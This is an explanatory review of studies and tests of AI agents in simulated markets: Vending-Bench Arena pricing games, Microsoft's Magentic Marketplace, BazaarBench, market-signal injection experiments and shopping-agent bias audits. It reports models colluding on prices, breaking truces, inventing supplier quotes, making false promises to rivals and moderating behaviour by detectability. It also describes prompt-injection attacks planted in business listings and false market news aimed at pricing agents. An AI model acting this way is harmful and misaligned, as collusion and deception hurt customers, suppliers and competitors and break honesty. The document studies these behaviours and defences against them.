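Fable 5's reasoning was inconsistent. In one run it rejected price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it to a competitor as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". NeuronFeed describes another case in which the model refused an invitation to join a cartel but privately planned to match the competitors' prices. That refusal could matter a great deal under competition law, even though customers would face the same prices either way.

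### Opus 5 and the models after it

The July round pitted Claude Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six runs. Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5 negotiated minimum prices and tried to divide the market by product category, while planning to break its promises by cutting the price of the most profitable goods. According to TechRepublic, it recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, but it later made similar proposals.

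Opus 5 also backed its agreements with commercial pressure. It began selling goods wholesale to its competitors and offered them discounts only if they kept to retail prices that suited it. Rivals have more reason to believe a threat to withdraw a discount than a threat to start a price war, because withdrawing a discount costs the wholesaler much less. Fable 5 had considered something similar in June, when it planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer.

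Across the six runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. These counts leave out how many truces each model made, so they don't show which was least trustworthy.

As TechFeed points out, Anthropic had announced days earlier that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings can be true, because a model may rarely deceive anyone across a broad set of tests and still do so often in a test that rewards only money.

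The newest round suggests that collusion is not a fixed habit of these models. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes four Arena games in September in which none of the three models colluded. Opus 5.5's predecessor had pursued collusion in every game. The opponents differed from those in July, which may explain part of the change, since collusion requires a willing partner. But Opus 5.5's reasoning shows that it considered collusion and rejected it about thirty times.

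However, all three September models lied to suppliers. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could read at the time, or if its reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused to give it. The competing supplier matched the false price. In another run, the model multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its last distributor's prices.

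Grok 4.7 made the same kind of claim, though a smaller one. It asked a wholesaler charging $2.55 to match $2.45, and two steps later told another supplier that the wholesaler's price was $2.45. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, and it also kept goods it hadn't been charged for. In these cases the agent does the manipulating, and its principal gains from the lie. A model that refuses to join cartels may still cheat its suppliers, so a company that tested only for collusion would have passed all three models.

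### Arena results and solo scores

The same models also ran the single-agent test, and press reports have mixed up the two sets of results. Opus 5's balance averaged $11,182 when it ran a machine alone, but TechRepublic presents that figure as its average from a year of competitive operation. In the Arena, where it had rivals, Opus 5 came second, but the headline of an article summarised by TechFeed says it colluded with them "to win" the simulation. TechFeed's own summary gets the distinction right.

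| Model | Solo balance | Arena balance | Arena round | Collusion in the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 | July | Proposed a price floor; broke two truces |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | July | Proposed or joined cartels in all six runs; broke 11 truces |
| Kimi K3 | – | about $3,200 | July | Broke one truce |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | September | None |
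| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | September | None |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | September | None |

The $11,182 came from an agent running alone, with no competitor to fix prices with, so collusion cannot have produced it. GPT-6 Astra has since beaten that record, averaging $15,515, also alone.

The Arena results give little evidence that collusion helps a model win. Fable 5, the only model to initiate price collusion in June, finished last. In July, Opus 5 ended about $400 behind GPT-5.6 Sol, even though TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over the six runs, compared with $655 for Sol. These results don't show that collusion is unprofitable, because an agent's balance also depends on how well it buys goods and keeps its machine stocked. Sol did not always deal fairly either, as one episode from the July round shows.

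### A floor of $2.15 and a price of $2.14

All three July agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. According to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes, Sol promised that they would all sell out at a profit within a couple of days. The others agreed, and Sol then cut its own price to $2.14.

Inc. Russia reports that Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and that the next day Opus also cut its price to $2.14. Sol, which had broken their agreement first, complained to management that Opus had broken it and demanded that Opus be fined or disqualified.

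Some invented sales figures show why a single cent was enough. Suppose customers buy 30 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest machine. At $2.15, the three agents sell ten bottles each at a profit of 65 cents a bottle, so each earns $6.50 a day. An agent that drops alone to $2.14 sells all 30 and earns $19.20 that day. If the other two match its price the next day, each agent sells ten bottles again, now at a profit of 64 cents a bottle, and earns $6.40 a day. The agent that cut its price first has gained $12.70 once and loses ten cents a day from then on, so it would take 127 days to lose what it gained.

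Matching the price is therefore almost no punishment. If the other two had answered with a price war down to $1.50, Sol would have lost $6.50 a day, wiping out its gain in about two days. Such a war would have cost the other two just as much, which may be why Opus only matched the cut.

The end date weakens these agreements as well. Every agent knows that the simulation stops after a year. On the last day, the agents have no future profit to protect, so each has a reason to cheat. If they all expect this, they also have little reason to keep the agreement the day before, and the same reasoning applies backwards through the year. Real firms seldom know the day on which their market will close. This is one way the Arena may make cartels look less stable than they would be outside it.

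The cartel broke up at once, but customers saved only one cent. The new price of $2.14 was still 43% above the $1.50 the bottle cost the seller, and competition should have pushed it much closer to that cost. The size of the overcharge is uncertain because nobody knows what these agents would have charged if Sol had never proposed a floor. But the floor gave all three a high starting price, and Opus's response kept the price high.

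Sol's proposal of a price floor also hurt its rivals. It was a false promise that manipulated them into keeping their prices up while Sol took their customers. A rival that believed in the floor would have stocked its machine for a share of the sales, and the unsold goods would then have tied up cash it needed for its daily fee and next order.

Suppliers can lose too, although the reports of this episode don't cover the effect on them. At higher prices customers buy fewer bottles, so wholesalers sell fewer. When a price agreement collapses overnight and one machine gets all the sales, the other agents may cancel or shrink their next orders. An agent whose margin has narrowed also has more reason to invent a lower quote from a competing supplier, as Opus 5 did in its negotiations.

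### What messages add

Every Arena agent has email, so the Arena cannot show how much of the collusion depends on email. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Agrawal, Teo and colleagues ran the same market with and without messages between sellers. Language models acted as sellers in a simulated continuous double auction, where sellers post asking prices, buyers post bids, and a trade takes place whenever a bid meets an asking price. The sellers colluded more when they could write to each other. How much they colluded also depended on the model and on pressure from authority figures who oversaw the sellers or conveyed urgency.

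The auction isolates the effect of communication much better than the Arena, but it leaves out most of the Arena's interesting features, such as stock, unreliable suppliers and wholesale deals between rivals. Its results support the view that email makes collusion easier, though the pricing experiments without messages show that agents can keep prices high without it.

### Does it matter that the models knew it was a simulation?

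An obvious objection to these findings is that the agents were playing a game. Andon Labs told them that only money counted, and management never punished anyone. The models were often aware that the market wasn't real. Opus 4.8 reasoned that the simulation allowed agents to coordinate prices by message, and Fable 5 considered skipping a payment to customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway". Perhaps a model that fixes prices in a simulation wouldn't do so in a real market, just as a person who lies in poker doesn't necessarily lie in daily life.

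According to Inc. Russia, Andon Labs researchers acknowledged that the models knew they were in a simulation, and that Vending-Bench provides individual observations more than a firm basis for ranking models by trustworthiness. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the company, replied that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has established that current models can. That is a good reason not to dismiss the results, but it isn't evidence that the same agents would fix prices in a real shop. To learn whether they would, researchers would have to vary how real the market appears to the agents and compare how often cartels form.

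Fable 5 would not commit insurance fraud in the simulation, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. The insurer was as fictional as the customers, so this refusal also counts against the idea that the models colluded only because it was a game. Andon Labs tentatively suggests that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an act, not on how much harm it does. Price-fixing and small lies are harder to flag than outright fraud. If this explanation is right, the model's own restraint is a poor safeguard in markets where cartels are hard to detect.

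Awareness of the simulation can also improve behaviour. Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude because it was "probably against the rules", and Andon Labs found that these refusals seemed to reflect concern about consequences more than ethical objections. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reasoned about integrity when it refused. A model that suspects it is being tested may therefore behave better in the Arena than in a business where it expects no monitoring. Such suspicion may also have contributed to Opus 5.5's thirty refusals.

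The profit instruction doesn't fully explain the collusion, because GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 had the same goal and did not collude. The goal is also realistic, since a firm that gives an agent control of its prices will probably ask it to raise profit and may not think to forbid collusion with competitors.

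## A simulated marketplace where sellers try to mislead buyers' agents

In the Arena, agents lied to their suppliers, and at least one supplier lowered its price as a result. Sellers can also gain by misleading consumers' agents about how good they are. In October 2025, Microsoft released a simulated market in which shopping agents deal with agents that represent businesses. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) uses it to measure how good a deal the shopping agents get and how easily a dishonest seller can change their choices.

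### How the market works

The larger version of the market has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. The businesses are either Mexican restaurants or home-improvement contractors. A restaurant customer wants one to three dishes and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating or live music.

The shopping agent first searches for businesses and gets their names and descriptions. It has to write to a restaurant's agent to learn the restaurant's prices or whether it has live music. The restaurant's agent answers with a message or a formal offer that lists dishes and prices. The shopping agent buys by paying for one of these offers, and no person approves the payment.

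Each purchase has a score, which economists call the customer's utility:

utility = V × F − P

V is what a satisfactory order is worth to the customer, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the dishes. F is 1 if the order includes every dish and extra the customer wanted, and 0 otherwise. P is the price paid. Suppose the dishes cost $11 on average, so V is $22. A $10 order from a restaurant with everything the customer wanted scores 22 − 10 = 12. An $8 order from a restaurant without the live music the customer wanted scores 0 − 8 = −8, which is worse than buying nothing.

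Consumer welfare is the sum of these scores over all purchases. The researchers compare it with the best possible result, in which every customer buys from the cheapest business that meets all the requirements. In the large restaurant market, that best result is about $2,200.

### Better search helps, but more results do not

With an ordinary keyword search, the stronger models did better than a random choice among restaurants that served the right dishes, and better than always choosing the cheapest of them. They did worse than a random choice among restaurants that had both the right dishes and the right extras. Most of the benefit therefore comes from finding a business that fits, and less comes from comparing prices.

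When the researchers gave agents the three best matches directly, GPT-4.1 came close to the best possible result. So an agent that can write to businesses and compare their answers can choose well from a good shortlist, but it has more trouble making the shortlist itself.

The researchers then kept the keyword search and raised the number of results from 3 to 100, and every model did worse. The agents should have had a great advantage here, since a person might give up after the first page. The table's figures come from Microsoft's own account, *Magentic Marketplace*, except where noted below.

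| Model | Welfare, 3 results | Welfare, 100 results | Share of best possible, 100 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | $1,850 | $1,700 | 77% |
| GPT-4o | $1,550 | $1,450 | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $1,700 | $1,350 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | $2,000 | about $1,100 | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $1,800 | $600 | 27% |

For GPT-5, Microsoft's text gives $1,400 with 100 results, but its chart description gives about $1,100, which matches the 44% fall in the paper. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so the decline may be a poor guide to its performance with more reasoning.

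Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to more than a hundred, but its results also got worse. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a long list leads agents to write to more unsuitable businesses. The replies add to the text the model has to read and make it more likely that one of the first offers is poor. A poor early offer would matter much less if agents waited for the others.

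### The first offer usually wins

In the restaurant market, buyers' agents usually took the first offer they received. When three offers arrived one after another, GPT-4o and the small open model Qwen3-4B paid for the first one every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 93% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 87%, and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in 80%. No model chose the third offer more than 7% of the time.

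Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the business that responds first. In the contractor market, GPT-4.1 chose the first offer in 60% of cases and the third in 13%, a ratio of 4.5, which is below that range. These percentages are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 purchases. With 15 purchases, a model that chooses the third offer at least once can reach a ratio of at most 14 to 1, so the existence of the bias is much more certain than the figure of 30.

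If all three offers are identical, a customer who takes the first one loses nothing and gets dinner sooner. The paper's companion test of list positions used identical businesses, and the test of offers does not seem to have compared a quick, poor offer with a slow, good one. Taking the first offer hurts customers in the larger market, where a later offer is often better.

Suppose two restaurants charge $12 and $9 for the same order, and agents take the first offer nine times in ten. If the $9 restaurant always replies second, it gets one order in ten. Cutting its price to $8 will not help if agents don't compare offers, but replying first could bring it nine orders in ten. The $12 restaurant has no reason to cut its price, and can even raise it as long as it stays fastest. Sellers would then spend money on faster replies instead of better food. This is a prediction from the bias. Bansal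 and colleagues did not observe it, because the businesses in their simulation did not learn from one sale to the next.

A marketplace could remove the advantage of speed by holding all offers for a minute and delivering them together. The researchers did not try this, and it might expose a separate bias, with agents favouring whichever offer was listed first. Newer models than those in this experiment still show order effects. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of how sellers' marketing affects shopping agents, found a strong tilt towards the first option. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, now requires a model to pass a check for such effects before treating its choices as evidence of its preferences.

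### False claims and planted instructions

To test manipulation, the researchers put misleading text into a business's description. The paper's six conditions are five attacks and an honest description for comparison, though Microsoft speaks of six strategies.

Three of the tactics would be familiar to shoppers. One business claimed awards and certificates it did not have. Another invented customer reviews and said it was the most popular in the city. The third tried to scare customers away from its competitors with false food safety warnings. Psychologists call this an appeal to loss aversion, because people tend to work harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain.

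The other two were prompt injections. The milder one was a fake official instruction for agents to choose the business regardless of anything else. The stronger one was a fake emergency notice that accused competitors of serious wrongdoing and told agents not to contact them.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all five attacks almost completely. (Microsoft's text attributes this result to Sonnet 4, but its chart is labelled Sonnet 4.5, as in the paper.) GPT-4.1 was similarly resistant. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted the false claims and the milder injection, but the stronger injection diverted some of its payments in the restaurant market.

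GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B did far worse, sending all of their payments to the dishonest business under prompt injection. The two open models also paid it more often when it claimed false credentials or popularity. Another open model, Qwen3-14B, almost never paid the dishonest business, but only because it rarely managed to pay any business at all.

The stronger injection combines two attacks that need different defences. An agent may obey the instruction not to contact a competitor, or it may believe the accusation and sensibly stay away. Software that stops a model from following instructions in a business's description would prevent the first mistake but not the second, because a false accusation is not an instruction.

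### What newer models fall for

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced the models in these experiments with newer versions, and crude injections now seem to work much less often. In a November 2026 test, a practitioner placed a note, hidden from human shoppers, that told AI systems to choose a particular listing. The listing won 14 of 6,156 shopping runs, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*. All 14 purchases came from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google's cheapest type of model in the test. The test used a single note in a different market, so it doesn't show that cleverer injections would also fail.

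In later experiments with negotiating agents, Microsoft found that aggressive demands and emotional appeals often failed to win a low price, but the same agents accepted that price when the other side cited an absurd, invented treaty. Microsoft hypothesizes that safety training prepares models for the threats its designers expect, and that nobody expected this one. If so, an agent's resistance to the five attacks above is weak evidence that it would resist an unfamiliar one.

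Sellers' agents can also invent their own lies. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market with 100 agents that both buy and sell. After 30 simulated days, one of five models, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, took over 20 of the agents for another week. With ordinary instructions, 15% of these agents' agreed sales went through even though the seller did not have the item or had overstated its condition. Telling the agents to exploit other traders raised the share to 33%, and to 55% for GPT-5.4. Average earnings rose from $20 to $33 a week, mostly from goods the sellers never had.

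The buyers in this market often could not detect the lie. They could not inspect goods sent by post, and inspecting goods in person returned the quality recorded with the listing. The results are therefore better evidence of what sellers' agents will do than of how gullible buyers' agents are.

### Nine models and a $6 candle

The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты покупают поддельные скидки в 37% случаев* (2026) reports that Slobodan Manic of the publication No Hacks ran the November test, which examines gullibility directly. He sent nine models, three each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to buy Christmas presents from invented shops. Each model could search the listings, ask him a question and buy.

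There were six kinds of present, with ten listings for each. In 3,240 of the 6,156 runs, one listing was a deal too good to be true, with a perfect rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a price a fifth to a quarter of the other listings' prices. One candle, for example, cost $6 and had 39,000 reviews, while the other candles cost between $24 and $40. The models bought the fake in 1,202 of these runs, or 37%.

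| Model | Runs in which it bought the fake |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 16% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 42% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet | 57% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 60% |

Each company's top model was its most careful, but the best result and the two worst all came from Anthropic models. A buyer therefore cannot infer much about an agent from which company made its model. All but one of the 3,240 runs appear to have ended in a purchase, so Opus did not achieve its score by refusing to shop.

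How often the models bought the fake depended heavily on the wording of the request. They bought it 19% of the time when the customer expressed no preference, 40% when he asked for the very best present and 53% when he asked for the best value. They also bought it more often when it was first in the list (65% of runs) than when it was anywhere else (34%).

In 315 runs, a model wrote that a deal looked suspicious, but it still bought the fake in 137 of them (43%), slightly more than the rate over all runs. Some models don't show their reasoning, so the two rates cover different mixtures of models, but the written doubts evidently gave customers little protection. In these runs, the models asked Manic a question only ten times, always about the size of the slippers.

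The method is fairly careful for a test that cost $69.97. Each listing appeared first equally often, and the numbers of runs are consistent with a balanced design in which every model received every request for every present 20 times with the fake among the listings. Manic also published all the requests and answers. But the 360 runs per model cover only six kinds of present, so they are less informative than 360 different purchases. The fake also differed from the other listings in rating, number of reviews and price at once. A second set of runs without the fake suggests that the rating had much of the effect, because the listing with 4.9 stars received 78% of those purchases and the one with a lower price received 16%.

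Some purchases of the fake may also not have been errors. The shops were invented, so the only proof that the deal was fraudulent is that its author meant it to be. Based on the listings, a $6 candle with the best reviews was the best value, and the models had no tool for checking the seller's history. Some people would probably buy it too, but the test had no human shoppers for comparison. The models' clearer failure was never asking the customer about the suspicious deal, though they could have.

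Manic used the models directly, without the ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude apps, which may add their own checks. Such checks can be unreliable. In 2025, iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* reported that Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, had sometimes bought an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart site in tests by the security company Guardio. When iTnews tried to make purchases with Comet, the browser filled a cart but refused to enter payment details.

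### False market news for pricing agents

Pricing agents also read text from outside, such as rivals' prices and market commentary. Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, tested what a competitor could achieve by tampering with that text. They used the same demand formula and costs as Fish and colleagues, with two or three sellers and 300 periods. In each attack, they changed only what one seller's agent read. They wrote its rivals' prices in another format (147 cents instead of 1.47), listed the sellers in a different order, or added one sentence of market commentary. None of these changes contained an instruction to the agent.

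The commentary had the largest effect. It included the false statement that the market was stagnating and demand was weakening. Demand never changed in the simulation, and the agents already had the figures that determined it.

Lee and Park report the results on a version of the collusion index that uses profits instead of prices. In the units of the earlier experiments, an index of 0 corresponds to a profit of $22.29 per seller in each period, 1 to $33.75, and about −1.95 to no profit. With two GPT-4o sellers, the false sentence lowered the index from 0.61 to −1.88, so average profit fell from about $29 to less than $1. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it fell from about $31 to $18. With Gemma-9B, a small open model from Google, the sellers went from earning about $21 to losing about $22, so they must have been selling below cost.

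Larger models were not reliably safer. The 14-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen-2.5 reacted more strongly than the 7-billion-parameter version, but the two largest versions reacted less than either. All twelve models in the study are now old, and nobody has published the same test on current ones.

Adding any sentence might have confused the agents, so the researchers also tried neutral sentences in the same place on three small models. None of these had a clear effect on its own, while the false news lowered profits in all three models. The results for number formats and ordering are harder to trust. Two Llama-8B sellers with no attack had an index of −1.19 in the main experiment but 0.79 in the neutral-sentence runs, which apparently used the same set-up. This gap is larger than the average effect of either formats or ordering on that model.

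This attack would be costly for a competitor. In markets with two sellers, the other seller's price moved by 83% to 99% as much as the target's, so the attacker's profits fell too. The attack might still suit a rich firm that wanted to drive a poorer one out of business. A large customer would also have a motive, because prices would be lower at least until the target went out of business. The attacker would need a way to alter what the agent reads, perhaps through a company that supplies market data. Lee and Park do not claim that anyone has done this in a real market.

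### Two defences and their side effects

Lee and Park tested two defences against these attacks. One cleans the text before the agent reads it, by putting some prices back into a standard format and deleting any line labelled as a market signal. Deleting the false sentence raised the GPT-4o sellers' average profit from less than $1 to about $23, still below the original $29. The GPT-4o-mini sellers' profit recovered completely.

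This is an easy test for the filter, because the label on the line it had to delete was known in advance. An attacker could leave the label out. The filter would also delete a true report that demand was falling, and a seller without this information will sometimes charge the wrong price. Demand was constant in the simulation, so the experiment could not measure this harm.

The other defence limits the price. Under the rules in its prompt, the agent must not sell below cost or change its price by more than 15% in a period, and it must stay between $1.00 and $2.50. Software corrects any price that breaks these rules. When an agent read the false sentence, the limits prevented losses but did not preserve much profit. Sellers using the four small models tested earned roughly $1 to $3 a period. A price of $1.70 can fall to the cost of $1.00 in four periods without breaking the 15% rule. With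 Claude Haiku 4.5, profits under attack were about $10 with the limits and $18 without them.

The limits also changed prices when there was no attack. Two Qwen-7B sellers without limits earned less than $5 a period because they charged too little. With the limits, they earned about $32, close to the monopoly profit, and their customers paid far more than the competitive price. One possible reason is that the prompt names a range whose midpoint, $1.75, lies between the competitive and monopoly prices, and the model may treat that midpoint as a suggestion. Lee and Park tested the prompt and the software together, so it isn't clear which of them raised the price.

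## Shopping agents swayed by position and labels

Shopping agents show biases even when sellers are honest, and the preference for the first offer in Microsoft's simulated market is only one of them. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) measures such biases one at a time in a mock shop called ACES (Agentic e-Commerce Simulator). Moving a product on the page or adding a label sometimes changed its sales severalfold, and the pattern differed between models.

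### How the mock shop isolates each effect

The shop sells eight kinds of goods, from toothpaste and staplers to fitness watches and washing machines. For each kind, a page shows eight real Amazon listings in two rows of four. The agent opens the page, takes a screenshot and puts one product in the cart. The prompt is a request for a good stapler, for instance, with a note that the shopper has no particular requirements and the agent should pick what would suit a typical person. The screenshot contains everything the agent needs, and there are no product pages to open.

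In a real shop, a product at the top of the page may sell well because of its position, or it may be there because it already sold well. To separate the two, the researchers made 500 versions of each page, shuffling the products and randomly changing their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They also attached three labels at random: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (the shop's own endorsement) and "Only X remaining". Products in the top row were then no better on average than those in the bottom row, so if agents chose them more often, the position was the cause, and the same reasoning applies to the labels.

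The researchers fitted a standard model of choice, the conditional logit, to the results. It gives each product a score, U, which adds up the effects of its position, labels, price, rating and reviews, plus a constant for everything else about that product, such as its brand. The probability that the agent chooses a product is e^U divided by the sum of e^U over all eight products. If a change adds β to the score of a product that the agent chooses with probability p, the new probability is

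p × e^β / (1 − p + p × e^β).

For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" label adds 1.06 to a product's score, which multiplies its odds of being chosen by e^1.06, or about 2.89. A product that the agent chose 10% of the time without the label would be chosen 24.3% of the time with it, since 0.289 / (0.9 + 0.289) = 0.243.

The first three rows of the table apply the fitted scores to eight identical products, each of which an unbiased agent would choose 12.5% of the time. The other rows start from a product with a 10% chance of being chosen and change one thing.

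| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of choices from the top row | 77% | 74% | 59% |
| Best position | Top row, second (27%) | Top row, first (37%) | Top row, third (20%) |
| Worst position | Bottom row, first (3%) | Bottom row, third (4%) | Bottom row, second (6%) |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
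| "Only X remaining" label | 9.3% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price 10% higher | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |

The scarcity label had a clear effect only on Gemini. All other label and attribute effects in the table are statistically significant, though Claude's penalty for the sponsored label is only barely so.

### Position

A preference for the top row may be reasonable, since real shops often put their most relevant products first. But this doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 strongly favours the first column while Claude Sonnet 4 favours the middle two. A seller whose product moved from the second column to the first would gain sales from GPT-4.1 and lose them from Claude Sonnet 4, even at the same price.

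A higher rating can offset a low position. By the fitted scores, a product in the bottom row needs about 0.25 more stars to make up for its place when the buyer is Claude Sonnet 4, 0.13 for GPT-4.1 and 0.06 for Gemini. Allouah and colleagues also estimate that a product moved to the top row could roughly double its price without losing sales when the buyer is Claude or GPT-4.1, but could raise it by only 17% with Gemini. The researchers kept their price changes small to avoid transforming the market, so a doubling probably lies outside the range they tested, and the exact figure is doubtful.

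Position effects remained when the researchers replaced the page with a plain text list of product data, so the effects did not come from reading screenshots. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first entry in the list, and Gemini favoured the third. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

More reasoning seems to reduce position bias. The ACES experiments excluded reasoning models, partly because shoppers would have to wait longer for them. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models at different levels of reasoning effort. Position affected the final choice mainly at the lower levels. Agents were also less likely to inspect products further down the list, but this effect was smaller than among human shoppers. Unlike people, they inspected products in the middle least. The ACES figures may therefore overstate the bias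 of agents that reason more, but a shop that wants quick answers could well run its agent at low effort.

### Labels

The agents' strong preference for products labeled "Overall Pick" is harder to judge than the position effects. The researchers attached the label at random, so it was meaningless in the experiment, but the agents couldn't have known this. A real shop might give the label to products with few returns and good reviews, and an agent that ignored it would then lose useful information. The shop might also give it to whichever product earned the shop the most money. Trusting the label is a bias only to the extent that the shop awards it for reasons the shopper doesn't share.

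The shopper's instructions can reduce this trust considerably. In the text version of the shop, the fitted scores imply that "Overall Pick" would raise a product's share of Gemini's choices from 10% to 73%. When Gemini is told to ignore position and prioritise price, the label would raise that share only to 22%. This is desirable, because a shopper who asks for a low price has less use for the shop's recommendation.

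All three models penalised the "Sponsored" label, which suggests that they discount advertising, but an advertiser usually gets a better position as well. If a product in the bottom row has a 10% chance of being chosen and its seller buys a sponsored place in the same column of the top row, the two effects together raise that chance to about 25% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 20% with GPT-4.1. With Gemini, the chance stays below 11%, so the advertisement makes almost no difference. In the text version, Gemini's penalty for the label was too small to distinguish from zero.

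Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026) reports on a study by Princeton and the University of Washington in which the user's interests conflicted with the platform's. When booking flights, 15 of 23 models favoured a more expensive sponsored option more than half of the time. The ACES agent served only the shopper, so its bias against advertising may not carry over to an agent that a shop or an advertiser pays for.

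### Purchases concentrated on a few products

In a separate experiment, the researchers changed only the order of the products and ran each model 1,000 times per category. Claude Sonnet 4 bought the Fitbit Inspire watch in 45% of runs, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini bought it in about 25%. The models never bought some products, including the Amazon Basics and Arrow staplers.

This concentration of purchases matters greatly to the makers of those staplers, but it isn't in itself a sign of bias. Every run had the same request and the same eight products, so a perfectly consistent agent would have bought the same one every time. Some of the variety came from the position bias, and an agent without that bias might concentrate its purchases even more. Human shoppers spread their purchases partly because they want different things. The concentration would matter most if millions of people sent agents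 shopping with vague requests, and it should shrink if the agents first found out what each person wanted.

### What persists and what changes between versions

All three models were more likely to choose products with low prices, high ratings or the shop's endorsement. Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues report the same broad pattern for newer models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview) in a later poster, also titled *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*. Endorsements raise sales, sponsored labels lower them, and position effects still differ between models. The poster gives no sizes for these effects, so it doesn't show whether they are shrinking.

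Other tendencies reversed between versions, with the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash preferring the bottom row and the official release preferring the top. Sales also shifted among the products, although the products hadn't changed. *The Shopping Agent's Scorecard* (Jinwala, 2026), a software vendor's blog post about ACES, reports that one brand of phone case fell from about 63% of a model's choices to about 5% after an upgrade. The post doesn't name the model, so the figure is best treated as an illustration.

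Newer versions of a model do not always choose better. In one test, eight listings were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose the higher-rated listing in 57% of trials, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 7% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 29%. When one listing was instead 1% cheaper, the same three models failed to choose it in 64%, 21% and less than 1% of trials. Sometimes a model did not notice the difference, and sometimes it noticed the better offer but still chose the "standard" price or rating.

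A fixed correction fails whether a bias persists or reverses in the next version. An instruction to ignore the persistent position bias did not remove it, and nobody can count on the next version to do so. When a bias reverses, a correction that used to offset it makes it worse. For example, software that marked down products in the top row to offset one version's preference would have made the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash even more biased towards the bottom.

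Shuffling the products before the model reads them should work better, because it doesn't depend on knowing the direction of the bias. No seller could gain by buying a particular place. A single shuffle would still leave the choice partly to chance, so the software would have to repeat it with the products in several different orders and take the most frequent answer. Allouah and colleagues argue that position bias probably needs a change in design, but they did not test shuffling. Shuffling also discards any useful information in the shop's own ranking.

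### A seller's agent rewrites the description

If shopping agents respond to what is on the page, sellers will adapt their pages to the agents. Allouah and colleagues first recorded what each model bought over 200 shuffled pages in each category. They then picked one product at random from those that had made some sales and had a second model act as its seller's agent. This agent received a screenshot, a list of the product's features and every competitor's market share. It could rewrite only the description and was told not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. The researchers then reran the same 200 pages with the new description.

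The product's market share rose on average by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. But in 18 of the 24 combinations of category and model, the new description had no significant effect. The other six gained between 9 and 24 points, including a mousepad that gained 21.8 with GPT-4.1 and a phone case that gained 23.6 with Gemini. If each category counts equally in the averages, the remaining products gained about one point or less on average, and with Claude they lost slightly. A seller would therefore have to try the rewrite and measure the result, which is easy in a mock shop but harder in a real one, where few sellers know their competitors' shares among AI buyers.

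Some of these gains may be honest. If a mousepad has a non-slip base that the old description didn't mention, adding that fact helps shoppers who want one, and the seller deserves the extra sales. But the new description might only reorder the same facts, or call the mousepad "the ideal choice for a typical person" because the agent's prompt contains similar words. Then the shopper learns nothing new, and any extra sales come from the agent's reaction to the wording.

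An experimenter could separate the effect of the information from that of the wording by listing the facts from the new description in a plain table, with the same facts for every rival product. If the mousepad kept its gain, the information was responsible. Otherwise, the gain came either from the wording or from rivals' descriptions leaving out features those products also had. ACES did not include this comparison. Its ban on invented features prevented false claims, but true ones can also exploit a bias, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain was deserved.

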